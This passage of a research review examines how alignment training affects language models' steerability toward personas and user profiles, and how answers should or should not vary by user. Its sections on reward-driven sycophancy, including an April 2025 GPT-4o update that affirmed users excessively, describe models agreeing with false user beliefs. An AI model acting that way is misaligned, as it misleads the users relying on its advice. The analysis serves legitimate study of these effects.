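| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1% | 40.4% | 1.50 | 4.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.1% | 40.6% | 1.74 | 4.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.6% | 39.4% | 1.57 | 1.76 |

Loss is higher when the model gives a lower probability to the answer the person really chose. Gemma's loss of 1.50 corresponds to a typical probability of about 22 percent, and a loss of 4.10 to less than 2 percent. The tuned model's accuracy fell by less than two points, but it was far too confident when it was wrong. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from .015 to .223.

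This overconfidence makes loss a doubtful measure of rigidity. A model that put nearly all its probability on one answer would have a high loss even if the examples changed that answer as much as they should. The fall in accuracy is better evidence that post-training weakens steerability, but it suggests a smaller effect.

Measured by loss, Llama declined less than Gemma and Qwen. On the multiple-choice and similar tasks, the tuned Gemma and Qwen did worse than their base models in all 50 comparisons, while the tuned Llama did worse in only 11 of 25. Llama was also the most flexible in the Chameleon ranking, but this resemblance is weak evidence. Only Llama and Qwen models appear in both studies, and the Qwen models belong to different generations. With two makers in common, the studies would agree on the order half the time by chance. The pattern also does not hold for accuracy on the World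 Values Survey, where Llama declined the most. Sorensen and colleagues did not measure how heavily each company had trained its model either.

Comparing a model with its own base version rules out size and pretraining data as explanations, but it does not show which part of post-training is responsible, because the assistants had been through every stage. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning may create strong expectations that examples cannot override, developers may train too much on tasks with one right answer, or models may overfit to particular benchmarks. Only the first of these would resemble persona rigidity.

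### Training a model towards one side

Dierking and colleagues provide the best evidence about cause, because they trained copies of the same model and controlled the strength of the training. They did this with GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma 4. GPT-4.1 mini was already a finished assistant, so its results show the effect of further training.

The questions came from CDEval, a collection of 2,953 everyday decisions covering six cultural dimensions. Each question offers two reasonable actions that reflect opposite cultural values. For example, a question about attitudes to uncertainty asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Dierking and colleagues trained 12 copies of each model, one towards each end of each dimension. They kept about half the questions for testing, including all those about work and family.

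They then measured three things on the unseen questions. The default is how often the model chose the trained side when the prompt specified no point of view. Steerability is how often it chose whichever side the prompt told it to favour. A question counted only if the model complied in both directions. The prompt told the model to follow the stated principle without exception, even against its own recommendation. Recognition is how often the model could identify which of the two answers expressed a stated principle, again for both sides.

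The table shows the results for Llama-3.1. The free-text scores come from a version without answer options, in which a language model rated each response from 1 to 7. A score of 4 is neutral, and 7 means the response fully took the requested side.

| Measure | At the start | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |
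| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Steerability in free text | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

The default starts at 50 percent because the figures average copies of the model trained in opposite directions. Steerability had already dropped to 27 percent after 48 training updates. By the end, the model chose the trained side on nearly every question, regardless of the prompt. The effect spread to subjects not covered in training, with steerability of about 1 percent on both work and family questions.

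Preference training had a similar effect, which grew with more training pressure (a higher $\beta$). With DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, steerability and recognition stayed above 80 percent at a $\beta$ of 0.5 and fell below 25 percent at a $\beta$ of 20. With RLHF on Llama-3.1, both declined during training at every $\beta$, and faster at larger values. The model, questions and number of updates were the same across settings, so the pressure must have caused the difference in steerability. Dierking and colleagues ran each setting only once, but they repeated the comparison across six dimensions and two directions.

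They also tested what happens when raters disagree. When 75 percent of the labels used to train the reward models favoured one side, the resulting models chose that side by default 93 percent of the time at the strongest pressure, about the same as the 92 percent with unanimous labels. With a 55 to 45 split, they chose the majority's side 70 percent of the time. Xiao and colleagues predicted this amplification of majorities.

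### Can't, won't and the recovery

Dierking and colleagues tested recognition and steerability on the same questions to separate "can't" failures from "won't" failures. They counted a "won't" failure when the model recognised the right answer for both sides but did not follow the instruction, and a "can't" failure when it could do neither. Most of the failures were "can't" failures.

They then trained the one-sided copies of Llama-3.1 only on recognition questions, with no instructions to adopt a view. Steerability rose from near zero to 95 percent on unseen questions, and most of the recovery took only a small number of updates. By default, the copies still took the trained side 90 percent of the time on average, though one of the 12 did so only 35 percent of the time. A developer could therefore keep a strong default and still restore the model's ability to take another view.

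This recovery makes it unlikely that one-sided training had erased the model's knowledge of the opposing view. The name "can't" may also overstate the problem. A model that had learned to pick the individualist option whenever it saw two options, for example, would fail the recognition test even if it understood both. The free-text results support this reading. When the fully trained Llama had to argue for the opposing side in its own words, it scored 5.12, compared with 6.28 before training. It argued less firmly for that side but still mostly followed the instruction, although it almost never picked that side's option from a list.

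A second experiment also weakens the link between recognition and steerability. Dierking and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 on American survey questions, towards the majority view of either very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans. Steerability on the political questions fell from 46 to 31 percent, but recognition rose from 13 to 33 percent. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66 percent. However, the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so the model may have learned to match its answers to whatever principle the prompt states.

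The free-text results matter more than the multiple-choice ones for someone who wants advice about tomorrow's talk. They suggest that one-sided training would weaken a model's response to instructions but not eliminate it.

### Where the results depart from the RLHF formula

The RLHF formula treats each prompt separately, and none of the one-sided training prompts contained an instruction to take a particular side. Read literally, the formula therefore predicts nothing about prompts with such an instruction. The large drop in steerability shows that what a model learns from prompts without one carries over to prompts that have one. Persona rigidity would probably require the same kind of transfer.

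One can add the assumption that the learned reward carries over unchanged. The formula then predicts the pattern in the example of the anxious and the confident user, where strong pressure hides the effect of the profile but preserves the ratio of the odds. The reward gaps that Dierking and colleagues measured make it possible to say how strong the pressure has to be. With unanimous labels, the typical gap between the two answers ranged from .08 to .50. For a gap of .3, training multiplies the odds of the trained side by

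$$e^{5 \times .3} \approx 4.5 \quad\text{at } \beta = 5, \qquad\text{and by}\qquad e^{50 \times .3} \approx 3.3\ \text{million} \quad\text{at } \beta = 50.$$

Suppose the starting model followed an instruction to take the opposing side with odds of 99 to 1. At $\beta = 5$ the odds would still be about 22 to 1 in favour of complying, while at $\beta = 50$ the model would practically never comply. This fits the faster decline at larger $\beta$. The decline at $\beta = 5$ is harder to explain, though its expected size depends on how strongly the starting model followed instructions.

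The formula predicts that a small $\beta$ puts little pressure on a model and keeps it close to where it started, so it should stay easy to steer. In free text, the models trained with the smallest $\beta$ were instead the hardest to steer. After RLHF, free-text steerability had fallen from 6.28 to 4.31 at a $\beta$ of 10, but only to 5.38 at a $\beta$ of 1000. All the models still scored close to 6 after 48 updates and declined with further training, so the amount of training mattered more than $\beta$.

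A likely reason is that the penalty in these experiments covered only the balance between the two answer options, so the rest of the model's behaviour was free to drift. When asked to choose an answer, the starting model put more than 90 percent of its probability on the two answer letters. At a $\beta$ of 10, the trained models put only 13 percent there, and the judge rejected nearly a third of their free-text answers as malformed. Some of the lost steerability may therefore come from general damage caused by narrow training. Commercial RLHF normally applies the penalty to whole responses, so it may cause less such damage.

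Steerability may not decline steadily with training either. Dierking and colleagues cite Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025), who found that models' reliance on a prompt that contradicts memorised facts first rose during instruction tuning and then fell. A little post-training may therefore help a model use what it reads, while too much may make it worse at this.

### Evidence that preference training improves steerability

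The strongest contrary evidence comes from an older paper, *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) told models to write statements from the point of view of a person with a given demographic and opinion, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement supported the assigned opinion, and its judgements agreed closely with those of human raters.

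All the models in the main comparison came from Meta's Llama 2. Models trained with SFT alone supported the assigned opinion 81.1 percent of the time, compared with 87.8 percent for those trained with DPO and 90.3 percent for those trained with RLHF. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to better instruction-following.

The RLHF models came from Meta and had different training data, so they are hard to compare with the others. The SFT and DPO models are easier to compare because both belong to the Tülu 2 family and come in the same two sizes. The published results split the SFT and DPO scores by topic and type of persona, which gives 18 comparisons, and the DPO model was more steerable in every one. This includes personas whose opinion is unusual for their group, for whom the stereotypical answer would be wrong. DPO raised steerability towards these personas by 4.4 to 6.5 points.

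Liu and colleagues found that the same RLHF training made the models' statements for a persona up to 58.2 percent less varied in meaning. The models took the assigned side more reliably but tended to express it in the same way. They also improved more for opinions associated with liberals and women than for those associated with conservatives and men. Preference training may have made the models better at following instructions in general while also favouring some views over others.

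These results can be reconciled with those of Sorensen and colleagues and Dierking and colleagues. Liu and colleagues started from models that had already been through SFT, so their comparison would not show a loss during SFT. Their prompts stated the opinion outright, and any statement that supported it counted as a success, even a caricature. Sorensen and colleagues set a harder task, in which the model had to work out an individual's views from a few examples. Dierking and colleagues did state the view outright, but their training rewarded one side of the same question they tested. Ordinary preference training instead covers many kinds of request and usually rewards a model for doing what the prompt asks.

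Liu and colleagues tested models from 2023, and current assistants get much more post-training. No newer study seems to have repeated their comparison of SFT and preference training for personas. Still, their result is a direct counterexample to the general claim that more alignment training means less sensitivity. Whether training reduces sensitivity depends on what it rewards and on how explicit the prompt is.

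### Psychological profiles

The claim that alignment training makes models less sensitive to psychological profiles remains untested. No published study seems to vary the amount of alignment training and then give the models such profiles. Dierking et al. (2026) name only two earlier studies of how post-training affects steerability in general, Sorensen et al. and Goyal et al.

Han and colleagues came close to testing this in *The Personality Illusion*. Before their experiments with agreeable and self-regulated roles, they gave personality questionnaires to six small base models and to the tuned version of each. The tuned models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, but did not differ significantly in extraversion or conscientiousness. Han and colleagues describe the shifts as about 1.5 standard deviations for openness, half for agreeableness and one for neuroticism.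 These figures seem to be rounded from the coefficients of a logistic regression, which are log odds rather than standard deviations, so only the direction of each shift is reliable.

The tuned models' scores also varied less on every trait except agreeableness when the researchers repeated the questionnaires with different system prompts and sampling settings. The size of the drop is uncertain because the paper gives it as 40 percent for the Big Five in one place and 60 to 66 percent across traits in another.

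One would expect this if post-training gave models a calm and friendly default personality, as the work on the Assistant Axis also suggests. But part of the change may come from tuned models being better at answering questionnaires. A base model that answers partly at random will score near the middle of each scale and vary a lot from one attempt to the next. Even if the default is stable, a profile might still change it. Han and colleagues gave roles only to the tuned models, so their results don't show whether the base models would have followed those roles more closely.

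Sorensen and colleagues also included a 120-item personality questionnaire. They measured the mismatch between each model's answer probabilities and a target distribution, where 0 is a perfect match. The mismatch rose from .126 to .347 in Gemma, from .093 to .405 in Qwen and from .087 to .131 in Llama. Again, the prompts described no particular person.

Research on psychological profiles usually starts with models that have already been tuned. *FATE-5* (2026), for example, compares several ways of making three tuned models express exact Big Five scores. The methods leave the models' original weights unchanged, so the comparison cannot show how alignment training affected the models.

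Fang et al. and Kumar et al. both used further training to change how models respond to a person, but they trained directly for that change, so neither study shows what ordinary alignment training does as a side effect.

The missing experiment would not be difficult, because the Olmo 3 copies that Karouzos and colleagues used are public and cover the base model, SFT, DPO and the final assistant. Researchers could give each copy the same role profiles and user profiles, with the neutral texts and repeated sampling that any such test needs. The base model would need a suitable format, such as an interview transcript to continue, and the other copies should receive the same format so that the prompt doesn't vary between stages. If only the noise floor changed from stage to stage, the apparent rigidity would be a product of the measure. Separate results for role profiles and user profiles would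 show whether training strengthens the assistant character without making the model less responsive to user profiles.

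## Which parts of an answer should change with the user, and whether training can secure it

A model that ignores a profile makes a mistake only if the profile gave it a reason to answer differently. Some parts of an answer should be the same for everyone, and training that only made models more sensitive to profiles would change those parts too.

### One question, two users

Suppose two people ask, "Should I leave my permanent job for a start-up?" They have the same contract, the same offer and enough savings to live on for four months, but one prompt describes the user as anxious and the other as confident.

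| Part of the answer | What should stay the same | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The notice period, how long the savings would last, the start-up's finances | How much explanation comes with them |
| Safety advice | Get the new contract in writing before resigning | The wording, and extra warnings for a user at higher risk |
| Recommendation | The standard of reasoning | The choice itself, if the users differ in how much risk they can bear |
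| Emphasis | Both users learn every fact that could decide the matter | What comes first and how much space it gets |
| Tone | Respect and honesty about uncertainty | Reassurance, bluntness and pace |

The word "anxious" is a fairly good reason to change the tone of the answer, but a poor reason to recommend staying in the job. The model could tell the anxious user that nothing has to be decided tonight, and go straight to the weak points of the offer with the confident user. But an anxious person may worry just as much about staying in a job they dislike, and a confident person may not have noticed that four months of savings is very little.

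Emphasis is harder to judge because it can change what people believe. If the anxious user gets three paragraphs on how start-ups fail and the confident user gets three on share options, they will have different ideas of the same offer even if every sentence is true. One check is to imagine each user reading the other's answer. The answers differ too much if either user would find a new fact that could change their decision.

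A model can reasonably add safety advice as it learns more about a user, but it should rarely remove any. If the anxious user also writes that they have stopped sleeping and see no way out, the model should address that before discussing the job. It should not drop a warning merely because a profile says the user is tired or confident. The safety failures in PresenceBench also suggest a risk of this.

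### Reasons to keep answers the same

Equal treatment is the most obvious reason to keep some parts of an answer the same for every user. Models have answered factual questions less accurately for users with little education, and have misjudged other people's emotions after reading an irrelevant user profile. No user would choose to have their profile used this way.

People also need to predict what an assistant will do. Someone might ask about the start-up offer in a panic on Sunday and again in a good mood on Tuesday. If the recommendation changes although the offer has not, they can't tell whether the advice is based on the job or on their mood. Adaptation also makes mistakes harder to find. To check the Chameleon study's 127 questions under all six profiles, a developer would have to read 762 answers.

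Adapting to a person's psychology also risks their privacy. The assistant has to infer or store information that many people would tell only a friend or a doctor, and its answers can reveal that information. Anyone who sees a reply that begins "Since you tend to worry" learns something about the user.

A label can also lead models to stereotype users, as when they advised autistic users to skip social events. "Anxious" covers people who avoid every risk, people who take risks and worry afterwards, and people who are calm about money but terrified of public speaking. Asking the user what worries them about the start-up would be more useful than guessing from the label.

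### Preference training can reward agreement

Persona rigidity would mean that preference training makes models respond too little to the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how this training can make them respond too much by increasing sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when the belief is false or unwise.

Suppose the contract requires three months' notice, and the user writes, "I'm fairly sure I can leave next week." Let $p$ be the probability that the model agrees before RLHF. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the agreeing answers, $m_0$ the average over the correcting ones, and $Z$ the average over all answers, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the training pressure. At the RLHF optimum, the probability of agreement has changed by

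$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{Z}.$$

Agreement therefore becomes more common whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. The change is small if $p$ is close to 0, so a model that is already confident about the facts is less at risk.

Under weak pressure, only the average reward of each kind of answer matters. Under strong pressure, a few very high rewards can dominate. Suppose the model agrees 20 percent of the time, and every correction scores 1 point. Nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, but the tenth is charming and scores 3. Corrections have the higher average, 1 against 0.3, and at $\beta = 0.5$ training lowers agreement to 17 percent. But agreement rises to 21 percent at $\beta = 1$ and 91 percent at $\beta = 3$. A developer who compared only average scores would wrongly expect training to make the model more honest at these higher values too.

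The bias towards agreement starts with the raters who compare answers. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if the reward model can represent raters' preferences exactly, answers that agree with the user earn a higher average reward than corrections whenever the average log odds of raters preferring them are positive. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still earn a lower average reward. If nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction by 60 to 40, and the tenth is a blatant falsehood that loses by 99 to 1, agreement wins 54 percent of the votes, but the average log odds are −0.09, so corrections earn the higher average reward.

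To see how common the problem is, the researchers added a user's wrong belief to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure." For each question, a model generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged a previous answer with "Are you sure?"

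They then sampled several answers from an SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward. Sampling more answers made the chosen one sycophantic more often on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the rest. A version of the model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic overall than the SFT version. The reward favoured correction on most questions, so preference training doesn't always encourage flattery. But it favoured the user's mistake in a third of cases, which is a serious fault if the model is used as an adviser.

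The best-known case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of models against their developers' published rules, notes that the update made the model excessively sycophantic, which OpenAI's rules prohibit. In an explanation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI said that the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it and the automated tests looked good, though some expert testers felt that something was off. OpenAI also found that stored memories of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that they did so broadly.

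### Reasons to adapt

The same answer can serve some people much better than others. Judges in *Safe for Whom?* rated the same sort of health advice as less safe once they knew the user was vulnerable. People poorly served by answers written for an average user also have to explain their needs every time.

The right recommendation can depend on the user even if all the facts are the same. Suppose the permanent job pays £50,000, while the start-up offers a 60 percent chance of £80,000 and a 40 percent chance of £20,000. The start-up pays £56,000 on average, so someone who cares only about the average should take it. Economists often describe a more cautious person with a logarithmic scale, on which each extra pound matters less than the one before. For that person, the start-up is worth as much as a certain income of

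$$e^{.6\ln 80 + .4\ln 20} \approx 46,$$

or £46,000, and the permanent job is better. A model that gave both people the same recommendation would be wrong for one of them.

However, this only supports adapting to risk tolerance, which a psychological profile measures badly. "The user is anxious" may describe one bad evening, but the choice of job could affect the user for years. If the profile doesn't show whether the anxiety is temporary or lasting, the model should ask how the user would cope with a year on £20,000, or give both recommendations and explain what each depends on.

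### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI ranks its published rules for model behavior by authority. Since September 2025, the order has been root, system, developer, user and guideline, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Nobody can override root rules in a conversation, while guidelines are the easiest to override. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lets contextual cues, background knowledge or a user's history override a guideline without an explicit request. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing.

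This arrangement fits the division of the job answer fairly well. Much of a model's style is a default that a profile could change. Under the April version, the facts in an answer to an objective question also must not change with the user's phrasing. The October 2025 version does not let personalisation override anything above the guideline level. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) keeps the distinction between fixed rules and defaults that users can change.

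OpenAI revised the rules again in August 2026, clarifying how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which is directly relevant to sycophancy. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects such announcements, lists a further revision on 29 October 2026 with clearer guidance on memory and personalisation.

OpenAI's rules for distressed users separate tone from substance. In October 2025, OpenAI extended its guidance to signs of delusion and mania, asking models to acknowledge a user's feelings without reinforcing false or harmful ideas. In December 2025, it added principles for teenagers that call for earlier intervention and stricter limits on role-play, so it wants safety advice to depend on at least one fact about the user, their age. In January 2026, it changed the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant to adapt its tone better to the context, while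 users could still set a style and warmth level.

Anthropic asks for something similar in the constitution for its Claude models, which it published in January 2026. Claude may adapt its tone to the setting or take on another voice when someone has a legitimate reason to ask, but its values and underlying personality should stay the same, as an actor's do across different parts. Anthropic also wants Claude to be tactful without being dishonest.

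Both companies therefore want the model's character to stay stable while its manner adapts to the user. This is compatible with Lu and colleagues' finding that holding models near the assistant end of the Assistant Axis made them safer without lowering their scores on emotional intelligence. But the rules leave the hardest judgement to the model, which is whether a word like "anxious" is enough reason to recommend a different choice. Training can also produce behaviour that the developer's rules forbid, as it did in the GPT-4o update.

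### Spectrum Tuning

Spectrum Tuning is an attempt to restore the steerability that ordinary post-training reduces. Sorensen and colleagues collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, all of them tasks in which the right output varies. Some consist of one person's answers to a survey, others of poems in a particular form or random draws from a set of numbers. The training works as follows:

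1. Start from a base model and choose a task.
2. Write a description of the task, followed by several examples in random order. Leave out the description a fifth of the time.
3. Train the model to predict only the outputs, such as the person's answers, and not the description or the questions.
4. Stop after one pass through the data.

When the model predicts the first output, it has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the likely answers. After that, it can improve its predictions by using the outputs it has already seen. If someone has chosen the cautious option three times, the model should expect a cautious fourth choice without being certain of it. SFT usually shows one good answer per prompt and gives the model little practice at this. Stopping after one pass through the data helps prevent overconfidence.

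Sorensen and colleagues tested the method on tasks from sources they didn't use in training. The table gives averages for the same Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they used to compare base models with assistants. Loss and accuracy are relative to the base models with Spectrum Tuning. The mismatch is the distance between the model's answer probabilities and a target distribution, usually one of human answers. The last column counts the different valid answers in 100 attempts when the prompt gave only a description.

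| Version | Loss | Accuracy | Mismatch | Different valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.19 | 0.99 | .083 | 5.8 |
| Assistant | 2.62 | 0.98 | .228 | 11.7 |
| Base model with Spectrum Tuning | 1.00 | 1.00 | .069 | 36.7 |
| Assistant with Spectrum Tuning | 1.08 | 1.02 | .069 | 33.4 |

Spectrum Tuning greatly improved the spread of the answers and the model's confidence in them, but barely improved accuracy. Across 15 multiple-choice comparisons with the base models, accuracy was higher in three, lower in two and about the same in ten. The method is therefore better at making a model's answers reflect differences among people than at predicting what one person will choose.

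The last row is the most relevant to persona rigidity. After Spectrum Tuning, models that had already been trained as assistants matched the target distributions as closely as the tuned base models did. Ordinary post-training had evidently not destroyed their ability to represent different people, which is consistent with the recovery that Dierking and colleagues achieved through recognition training.

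Models trained with Spectrum Tuning did about as well as their base models on tests of general ability, but generally worse than the assistants. In conversation, they often failed to follow precise requests, such as a request for an answer in five words. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers may need one model for chat and another for representing people, or a way to combine the two when generating answers.

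Their personality questionnaire used no psychological profiles. For the job question, a model trained with Spectrum Tuning might predict quite well whether the user will resign and still give poor advice about whether to resign.

### Matching a target mix of answers

Dierking and colleagues propose a method that leaves the reward as it is and controls how often each point of view appears. A developer first chooses a target $q$, such as an even split between two views on questions where people reasonably disagree. Training then maximises

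$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q),$$

where $p$ is the mix of views in the model's answers. The first two terms are ordinary RLHF, and the third penalises a mix that is far from the target. A smaller $\eta$ makes this penalty stronger.

They prove two theorems about the best solution for a single prompt. One is that the penalty changes how often the model expresses each view, but not which answers it prefers within a view. If good and bad arguments for resigning appeared in a ratio of 9 to 1 under RLHF, they still would. The other theorem gives the new mix:

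$$p(s) \propto p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\,q(s)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\beta}{\beta+\eta}.$$

This is a compromise between the mix that RLHF would produce and the target. As long as $\eta$ stays fixed, no view in the target disappears completely, however large $\beta$ becomes.

If reassurance and practical steps count as the two views, we can also use the formula to calculate what the method would do for the anxious and the confident speaker. After RLHF at $\beta = 5$ with a reward that ignored the profile, the model rarely reassured either of them. The table shows the effect of adding the penalty with $\eta = 1$.

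| Training | Reassurance for the anxious user | Reassurance for the confident user | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF alone | .03 | .002 | 16 |
| Target of 50 percent for everyone | .35 | .26 | 1.6 |
| Target of 80 percent for the anxious user and 20 percent for the confident one | .63 | .10 | 16 |

Using the same target for everyone brings reassurance back, but both users then get it at similar rates. The ratio between their odds of getting reassurance falls from 16 to 1.6, because the penalty pulls both towards the same mix of answers. Making a model's answers more varied is therefore a different goal from adapting them to the user, and can weaken the effect of a profile. A target that depends on the profile avoids this, but somebody then has to decide how often anxious people should get reassurance.

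The practical version, stance-distribution matching, departs from the theory. One language model selects the prompts relevant to the chosen disagreement and rates each answer on a scale from 1 to 7 between the two views. To save samples, the training compares the target with the pooled ratings for all the relevant prompts. A model could therefore match the target by taking one side on half of the questions and the other side on the rest, while giving every user the same answer to each question.

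Dierking and colleagues reported two preliminary runs on a small Llama model, using the cultural questions from their other experiments. Each run rewarded one side of one cultural dimension and set a target for another. In the first, the share of default answers on the rewarded side rose from 43 to 97 percent, while the mismatch with the target fell from .58 to .24. In the second, the share rose from 82 to 91 percent and the mismatch fell from 1.12 to .67, mainly because fewer answers were neutral.

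So a developer can train a model strongly in one respect and still control its mix of views in another. The runs tested only default answers on cultural values, without psychological profiles, and Dierking and colleagues say the method does not guarantee steerability.

### Rewards fitted to one user

A reward that depends on the user addresses adaptation more directly. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume that people's tastes differ in a limited number of ways. They write the reward for user $u$ as a weighted sum,

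$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_k w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y),$$

in which everyone shares the base rewards $\phi_k$ and only the weights $w_{u,k}$ are personal. About ten responses from a new user are enough to estimate the weights, so the developer doesn't need to train a separate reward model for each person.

Suppose one base reward measures reassurance and another measures practical detail, with weights of 2 and 1 for the anxious user and 1 and 2 for the confident user. A point of reassurance then adds 1 more to the total reward than a point of practical detail for the anxious user, and 1 less for the confident user. RLHF with these rewards would widen the gap between the answers the two users receive, as in the earlier example of a reward that took the profile into account.

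Human evaluators preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67 percent of the time. That is a real gain, but comparing them with answers personalised for somebody else would be a harder test, as it was in PresenceBench.

The method learns from a user's choices and does not need a psychological profile. This avoids some stereotyping, since nobody has to guess what "anxious" implies. It also means that the result provides little evidence about stated profiles, which *Personalized RewardBench* found are hard for reward models to use in raw form. Choices a user made while calm may also be a poor guide to what they need when they panic the night before a talk.

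Personal rewards could also make sycophancy worse. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers, because that person is likely to believe any mistake in the prompt. They have not tested this, but it would apply most clearly to a reward fitted to one user's own ratings. For example, a user who is sure they can leave next week may well prefer an answer that agrees.

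Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement, which is about 1.2 points at $\beta = 3$ in the example with the charming answers. This penalty would return agreement to the original 20 percent, but not below it. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) showed that subtracting a penalty for agreement reduces sycophancy when the reward is used to pick the best of several answers. Shapira and colleagues leave testing the smallest sufficient penalty to future work. Any such penalty requires a reliable way to detect both the false belief and the agreement.

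A developer could also fit the personal weights only to tone and emphasis, and score accuracy the same way for everyone. But reassurance and agreement often occur together, so a reward model fitted to a user who likes reassurance might also give higher scores to answers that confirm the user's mistakes. The developer could test for this by having the reward model score a gentle correction and a gentle falsehood about the notice period, and checking that the correction scores higher with every user's weights.
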